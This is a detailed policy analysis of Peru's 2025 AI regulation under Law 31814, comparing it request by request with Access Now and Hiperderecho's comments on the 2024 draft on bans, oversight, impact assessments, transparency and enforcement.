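Under article 19, people could ask for a clear explanation of an AI-assisted decision that significantly affected them. Access Now and Hiperderecho considered this right essential for establishing who is civilly or criminally liable when a system causes harm. But they doubted that the PCM could simply "ensure" explainability, as promised in the draft's principles. Explanations depend on technical features that developers must build in from the start, and experts had not agreed on standards for them.

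Hiperderecho asked the PCM to connect the right to have a decision explained with liability for the damage the decision causes. For example, if a ministry refuses a woman a place in a social programme because her household uses too much electricity, an explanation would let her show that three families share the meter. Without it, she might never discover the error, let alone prove that it caused her loss.

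The draft already had parts of this connection. Article 19 required implementers to tell people who was responsible for a decision and what rights they had, and article 21 let anyone harmed sue the provider, distributor, importer or implementer. But the draft did not settle what happens when an implementer cannot explain a decision. A rule requiring the implementer to prove that its system had not caused the harm would have made the right easier to enforce, though it probably belongs in a law. The two organisations came closest to proposing one when they urged the PCM to recognise the "risky nature" of any system that takes over human tasks. Article 1970 of Peru's Civil Code already makes people liable for harm they cause through a risky object or activity, without the victim having to prove fault. Some systems that take over human tasks, such as spelling checkers, probably would not qualify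 as risky.

The draft also left unclear who would enforce its rules. Article 6.b required the Secretariat to "evaluate and supervise" the adoption of AI throughout the country. Access Now and Hiperderecho found this vague and asked for a list of the specific legal actions the Secretariat could take. The education experts also wanted clear roles for the institutions involved. Article 17 was slightly clearer, directing the Secretariat to monitor compliance with the rules on risk, but it too left the details to later guidelines. Only the data protection authority had express power to impose penalties, and only for breaches of data protection law.

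A list of actions could have clarified the Secretariat's powers without enlarging them. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo later wrote that people disagreed about whether the Secretariat could inspect or penalise private companies, because its powers come from the rules on digital transformation. They thought article 21 was a step forward on liability but would have limited practical use without a competent body.

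### Impact assessments and human oversight

The draft did not mention human rights impact assessments, which examine, before a system is deployed, how it could affect people's rights. It promised ethical guidelines that would include an approach to "ethical impact assessment", but did not explain the term. Access Now and Hiperderecho distrusted ethical assessments and asked for human rights assessments instead. They described ethics as a branch of philosophy that starts from doubt and need not reach a conclusion, and cited an inventory of more than 170 ethical proposals for AI. They argued that officials and companies must justify their actions on the basis of law and human rights. Osiptel's reviewers also complained that the draft referred to ethics without defining it. The education experts were more comfortable with the term, but they used it to ask for fairly concrete protections: privacy,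 data security and informed consent.

In practice the two kinds of study can be very similar. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo list "ethical" assessment among the names for this type of safeguard, and quote a UNESCO report on Peru that recommends mandatory human rights assessments and suggests UNESCO's ethical tool for carrying them out. Human rights assessments have the advantage of a legal standard. If a study finds that a school admissions system discriminates, a rejected family can use that finding in court, where a finding that the system is ethically questionable would help them much less.

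The request for a study needed more detail. Implementers of high-risk systems already had to evaluate their risks and have a third party check their controls, so the PCM would have had to work out what the study added. The two organisations also expected the study to provide evidence for classifying a system by risk, so every system would have needed at least a short version before it was classified. They asked for a study only before deployment, while the education experts wanted continuous evaluation of AI in education. By 2025 León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo were also recommending assessments before, during and after deployment, because risks change as people modify a system.

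The draft's principles required human oversight only "when circumstances warrant". Access Now and Hiperderecho said this made oversight the exception and proposed requiring it for all high-risk systems. They admitted that the change was mainly one of form, since article 16 already required a person who could interrupt, review and correct a high-risk system. Their wording might even have narrowed the principle, because the draft's version could cover a medium-risk system if the circumstances were serious enough. Requiring oversight "at least for high-risk systems" would have avoided that.

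Their follow-up questions were more valuable. They asked who would do the overseeing, what qualifications that person would need, and how anyone would check that it had happened. Amauta.Pro, which is used to draft orders in cases concerning people at risk of violence, shows why these questions matter. According to one of its coordinators, a worker who used to produce two draft orders a day could now produce four an hour, including about fifteen minutes to review each one. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a simple case, but a reviewer who works at that pace all day will be tempted to trust the machine.

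### A place in the discussion

Access Now and Hiperderecho asked the PCM to add multi-stakeholder participation to the regulation's guiding principles. This would have changed little legally, because the draft already incorporated the principles of Law 31814, including plurality of participants. They also wanted the technical community listed alongside civil society, business and universities, as it was in Peru's alliance for a safe internet and an early draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact. Neither change would have obliged the Secretariat to consult anyone about the guidelines and technical standards it was to develop, because under article 9.2 it "may" invite outside participants but does not have to.

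They had reason to worry about being left out. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo calculated that congressional committees requested 90% of opinions on Bill 2775 from state bodies and the rest from a single business organisation. Congress did not ask any judicial body, even though the bill promoted AI in the courts.

The joint comments ended with a request to take part in the sessions on the draft. The education experts were friendlier, supporting the draft and offering the Secretariat their network as a source of specialists. On 1 June, the day after the joint comments, the Secretariat held an open online session where officials summarised the draft and anyone could raise a hand to speak. This was more than Congress had offered, but a single call left little time to work through objections to a draft of 38 articles. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo later asked the Secretariat to publish all the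 written comments, with a count by sector, so that people could see who had taken part and what they had asked for.

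## The 2025 regulation compared with Hiperderecho's requests

Anaís Zavala, a regulation specialist at the Digital Secretariat, told Congress's science committee in April 2025 that the May 2024 draft had drawn about 1,000 contributions (Congreso de la República, *16.ª Sesión Ordinaria*, 2025). The Secretariat then wrote a second draft and asked the government's commission on regulatory quality to exempt the draft from a regulatory impact analysis. The commission refused because the rules would cover private firms as well as public bodies, and the Secretariat consulted the public again.

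*Nuevo proyecto de reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*, from the legal newsletter ailegaltech, dates the second draft to 19 November 2024. The consultation ran from 25 November to 6 December, less than half the time allowed in May, but drew more than 2,300 contributions. Zavala reported that the Secretariat had accepted over 60% of them fully or partly. She did not separate full from partial acceptances, so a corrected word may count the same as a new ban. She also named no organisations, and it is unclear whether Hiperderecho took part. It is also unclear whether the PCM published replies. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo later asked it to publish the comments, which suggests that even those were not public.

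By April 2025 the draft had shifted towards promoting AI. Zavala told the committee that the new version gave more room to innovation and finance. She said it would create no new compulsory posts and would encourage companies to adopt codes of conduct and impact assessments by offering them official recognition. She expected approval in June. President Boluarte signed the decree on 8 September, and the gazette published it the next day as the PCM's *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025).

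### Request by request

In the table, "met" means the final text provides what Access Now and Hiperderecho asked for, whatever the reason. Article numbers refer to the 2025 regulation, and "FP1" is its first final provision.

| Request | Result | 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Base the rules on rights instead of risk classes | Not met | Keeps risk classes (art. 22), though it defines them partly by harm to rights and makes rights protection a principle (art. 7.c) |
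| Define medium and low risk, with criteria for unforeseen systems | Partly met | Replaces both with one residual class, "acceptable risk" (art. 22.2); adds a general clause for unlisted high-risk uses (art. 24.1.j) |
| Ban subliminal techniques without a harm test | Met | Looks to the system's purpose, not the likely harm (art. 23.1.a) |
| Ban the exploitation of vulnerable groups, even if unintended | Partly met | Drops the harm test but requires an aim of changing behaviour (art. 23.1.a) |
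| Ban social scoring outright | Not met | Bans it only when the results are discriminatory or disproportionate and violate rights (art. 23.1.d) |
| Ban automated recognition in public spaces | Partly met | Bans real-time identification, with exceptions (art. 23.1.e) |
| Ban biometric inference of politics, sexual orientation and emotion | Partly met | Bans the first two (art. 23.1.d); treats emotion inference at work and in education as high risk, with medical and safety exceptions (art. 24.1.i) |
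| Define biometric identification and categorisation | Not met | Defines neither (art. 6) |
| Ban crime profiling and the other police uses listed with it | Partly met | Bans predicting that someone will offend from a profile or personality traits (art. 23.1.f); allows support for human assessment based on verifiable facts (art. 23.4) |
| Name private companies | Met | Names private-sector organisations (art. 3.c) and gives them their own chapter (arts. 31–33) |
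| Define each duty-holder and separate their duties | Partly met | Defines developer, implementer and user (art. 6), but gives the first two most duties jointly (arts. 25, 31) |
| Vary the rules by firm size | Partly met | Sets separate deadlines for small firms (FP1) and promotes their access to test environments (art. 18.2), with the same duties |
| Allow time for existing systems to adapt | Met | Phases in the main duties over one to four years (FP1) |
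| Leave judging outside the rules | Not met | Covers the judiciary (art. 3.a, FP1) |
| Add safeguards for AI in judging | Partly met | Requires human oversight in justice, but only of high-risk systems (art. 28.11) |
| Create a detailed public register | Not met | Drops even the draft's quarterly list |
| Link explanations to liability | Not met | Requires explanations (art. 25.3) but has no article on liability for damage |
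| Require human rights impact assessments | Partly met | Requires them of public bodies for high-risk systems (art. 30.1); leaves them voluntary for private firms (art. 32.1) |
| Require human oversight of all high-risk systems | Met | Requires it of all AI systems, as a principle (art. 7.h) |
| Say who oversees, with what qualifications, and who checks | Partly met | Requires trained staff who can stop or correct a system (arts. 28.11, 31.4), but no check that they do |
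| List the Secretariat's supervisory actions | Met | Lists them (arts. 8, 34, 35), without a power to fine |
| Make participation a principle and name the technical community | Partly met | Provides for public sessions and working groups (art. 9.7), but adds no principle and does not name that community |

The register is the clearest step backwards. Access Now and Hiperderecho had wanted to expand this quarterly list of public AI systems, but the PCM removed it. Public bodies must still publish the source code of AI systems paid for with public money. That helps programmers who already know a system exists, but not citizens trying to find out which agencies use AI. The Secretariat has a web portal for information from public bodies, but the decree sets no minimum content or timetable for submissions. Private firms must keep an "accessible" record of how each high-risk system works and where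 its data comes from, but the decree does not say who should have access.

Under article 30 a public body "must" carry out an impact assessment before developing or deploying a high-risk system, while under article 32 a private firm "may" do so voluntarily. Zavala's remarks in April show that this distinction was deliberate. Summaries of the regulation differ on the point, and León Pacheco's makes assessments look compulsory for both by listing them among the key measures for public bodies and private companies. A firm that volunteers must keep its findings for at least three years in case a court or regulator asks for them. A cautious lawyer might well advise against creating that evidence, and the only reward for doing so is recognition from the Secretariat.

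#### The shorter high-risk list

Article 24 omits three items from the May 2024 draft: biometric identification, support for judges, and the long list of police and prison tasks. Its lettering jumps from b to e, possibly because items were deleted. The article does not list the administration of justice, although CELE counts it among Peru's high-risk sectors. The decree mentions justice elsewhere, for example in the timetable and in the duty of human oversight, but those provisions do not make a system high risk.

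A tool such as Amauta.Pro, which drafts protection orders in northern Lima, would therefore have to come under the general clause. That clause covers uses that endanger life, safety, rights, freedom or dignity and that also carry a high probability of stigma, discrimination or cultural bias, or are very complex for humans to supervise. A court that believed its staff were supervising the tool well could conclude that the clause did not apply, and so avoid the compulsory impact assessment and the specific oversight rules. Hiperderecho had asked for stronger safeguards in this area, and the May draft's explicit listing protected people better than the final text does.

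The result was similar for police uses. The PCM banned the prediction of individual crimes, which was the best-justified part of the request. But it dropped the express duties for AI used to check evidence, manage prisons and assess who might become a victim. These uses are now high risk only if the general clause or another item covers them.

#### Exemptions, harm and explanations

Article 4 exempts AI used for national defence and security, provided it respects principles including non-discrimination, proportionality and human oversight. The May draft did not contain this exemption, and the joint comments had criticised such exemptions in general terms. The condition is hard to enforce because the articles on supervision do not apply to exempt systems.

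The decree's ban on manipulation drops the requirement of "considerable harm" and still covers deception, which Hiperderecho's own wording had left out. But article 22 describes prohibited uses as having an irreversible, significant and negative impact, so a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover a milder technique. Article 23 is probably better read as a complete list, since it bans systems by their purpose. CELE, by contrast, worries that nobody can tell prohibited manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and that the ban could cover news recommendations or targeted political advertising. Removing the harm requirement makes that problem worse. It was still a reasonable tradeoff for subliminal techniques, but it is harder to defend for the much broader phrase "deceptive or manipulative".

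The right to an explanation became narrower. In the May draft it covered any AI-assisted decision with a significant effect, while article 25 of the regulation concerns high-risk systems. The woman refused a place in a social programme over a shared electricity meter would probably keep her right, because access to social programmes is on the high-risk list. But the article refers to decisions that the system takes, so if an official signs off on a recommendation, the ministry could argue that the official made the decision. The regulation also drops the draft's article on suing providers, distributors, importers and implementers, although victims can still rely on ordinary civil law.

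### Face-recognition cameras in a town square

Suppose that a municipality installs cameras in its main square that compare every passing face with a database, live.

The May 2024 draft allowed this as a high-risk use. The municipality would have needed an independent check of its risk controls, automatic logs, and a person able to interrupt the system and correct its results. Access Now and Hiperderecho proposed an article 15.1 that would have made the cameras illegal whatever their purpose.

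The 2025 regulation prohibits "real-time biometric identification for the categorisation of natural persons in public spaces", with two exceptions. The first is biometric verification whose only purpose is to authenticate a digital identity. The second is the preliminary investigation of these serious crimes:

- crimes against life, body and health, such as aggravated homicide, contract killing, serious injury and femicide;
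- crimes against liberty, including searches for missing people to support the investigation of serious crimes such as kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- crimes against property, such as aggravated robbery and extortion;
- crimes against public administration;
- money laundering, illicit drug trafficking and illegal mining;
- crimes in Titles XIII and XIV of the Penal Code, which the decree describes as those against human dignity and sexual freedom;
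- crimes under Law 30077, against organised crime.

Under the decree, a municipality may not scan a square with cameras simply to deter trouble. It may use the cameras to help find a suspect in an extortion case, though the decree does not specify who can invoke this exception, and municipalities do not investigate crimes themselves. It may use them to find a confused pensioner who has wandered off only if someone suspects a serious crime.

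The exception is wide because cameras used to find one suspect have to scan everybody. CELE notes that the decree requires neither a judge's prior authorisation nor independent supervision, and warns that the police could use the list of crimes to justify identifying people at protests. The list supports that concern because it includes "crimes against public administration", which in the Penal Code cover resisting authority as well as bribery. The European Union's exceptions are also broad, but for suspects they apply only to listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

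A more basic problem is that the ban, read literally, covers identifying people only when the purpose is to categorise them. The municipality could argue that matching faces to a wanted list is allowed because it categorises nobody. CELE reads the article as a general ban on real-time identification, which is probably what the PCM intended. Hiperderecho's proposed definitions would have made the difference between identification and categorisation clear, and might have led the PCM to correct the sentence.

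This ban does not cover recorded footage. If the municipality searched a recording of a march, the only obstacle in article 23 would probably be the separate ban on mass surveillance, which applies when surveillance either has no legal basis or affects rights disproportionately. Disproportionate mass surveillance is therefore illegal even if a law authorises it, contrary to CELE's criticism that the ban allows any mass surveillance authorised by law. It is harder to say who would decide whether a particular search was disproportionate.

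If an exception applies, the municipality may have fewer duties than under the May draft, because biometric identification is no longer on the high-risk list. Even if the general clause covers the cameras, the impact assessment becomes compulsory only in September 2028 for some types of municipality and is optional for others.

### Whether the comments had any effect

A match between a request and the decree does not prove that Hiperderecho influenced it, and the EU's AI Act is another likely explanation for most of the matches. The Act also bans real-time identification, biometric inference of sensitive traits and the prediction of crime from profiles, and the exception in the decree's article 23.4 closely follows the Act's wording. The joint comments presented the Act as a model too. Congreso de la República's *Acta Décima Sexta Sesión Ordinaria* (2025) records that in April 2025 the Secretariat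 listed the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and six countries as its foreign and international references.

Two other matches are slightly stronger evidence of Hiperderecho's influence. Zavala defended covering private firms by arguing that the state cannot protect human rights in only one sector, which is close to the argument in the joint comments. But she derived it from the aim of Law 31814, and the May draft already covered the private sector in part. The joint comments also cited Peru's transparency law, which gave different kinds of public body different deadlines for setting up websites, and the decree has a similar timetable. However, businesses had their own reasons to want more time. Without the PCM's replies to the comments, the evidence shows only that Hiperderecho may have strengthened the case for changes that others also wanted.

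### Hiperderecho's response

Gaspar Clavo responded in September 2025 with a post on Hiperderecho's website, "Nuevo Reglamento de IA en el Perú". The full title includes the question of whether the regulation brings new guarantees against the misuse of AI systems. León Pacheco cites the post on one change, the separate set of duties for the private sector.

León Pacheco's own report, from the same month, is about the state of public data, which the joint comments had hardly touched. She argues that the regulation assumes public bodies can develop and run AI systems, and overlooks that many lack the reliable data to do so. A draft national strategy on data governance put the state's average maturity in managing data at 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. By July 2025, 96 of 378 public bodies had not created an account on the national open-data platform. The PCM, which wrote the regulation, did not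 appear there as a publisher.

Article 9 requires each body's data governance officer to promote data quality to avoid bias. León Pacheco cites a 2025 government survey that found only 11% of ministries had such an officer. She thinks it is not enough for the Secretariat to report failures to the Comptroller General, Peru's public audit office, because a report will not give a body the staff, money or usable data it lacks.

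This is a strong point about implementation, and the unreliable death records behind the court system Justo illustrate it. But weak data will not necessarily stop agencies from using AI. An agency can buy a system trained elsewhere and apply it to poor records, which is worse for the people in those records than having no system. León Pacheco's evidence therefore also supports the earlier request for impact assessments, at least for public bodies. She looks to the data strategy for a remedy because its draft proposed quality audits and a law penalizing failure to open data, while the draft AI strategy contained no measures on data management.

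### In force, with few penalties

The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2026, ninety working days after publication, as Osterling's *Alerta Legal 26.01.26* (2026) records. The bans have applied since then. The transparency rules in article 25 and the specific duties of public bodies and companies follow in stages:

| Due by | Public bodies | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Executive, Congress, judiciary, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
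| September 2027 | Social health insurance, regional governments, public universities, state companies | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A, B and C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| September 2029 | None | All other uses |

Municipalities of types D to G may decide for themselves, according to their resources. The separate deadlines for small firms do not always give them more time. A small supplier to the mining industry appears to have until 2027, while a large mine has until 2028, and the decree does not specify which schedule prevails when both apply.

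The first group's deadline has passed, but it is unclear how many members have complied, and the decree does not require them to publish proof. The Secretariat must report the previous year's progress to Congress's science committee by the end of each March, so its 2027 report will be the first that could cover the September deadline.

In its June 2026 analysis, CELE calls for a thorough review of the framework. Besides criticising the bans, it objects that the decree does not recognise freedom of expression as a limit on the use of AI, or a right to anonymity in public. It also says that the transparency duties fall mainly on private actors, with no equivalent duties for the state. This is wrong about article 25, because the decree defines developers and implementers to include public entities, and the timetable sets dates for them to apply the article. The complaint fits the record-keeping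 duty better, since that duty appears only in the chapter on private organisations.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the regulation. The Secretariat can ask for information, issue recommendations and technical alerts, and refer suspected violations to other authorities, but it cannot fine anyone for breaking the regulation. The PCM could hardly have changed this by decree, because in Peru only a law can give an agency the power to impose penalties. A bill by David Jiménez Heredia, a member of the committee that heard Zavala, would add an article to Law 31814 so that breaches of the law and its regulation could be inspected and punished (text published by Congreso de la República). This would supply the missing legal basis, but it would also make breaches of "principles" punishable, and the decree's principles include broad requirements such as being clear, explainable and accessible. Congress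 has also requested opinions on Bill 13553/2025-CR, which would amend the law's article 4 on the Secretariat's role as national authority. It is unclear how far either bill has advanced.
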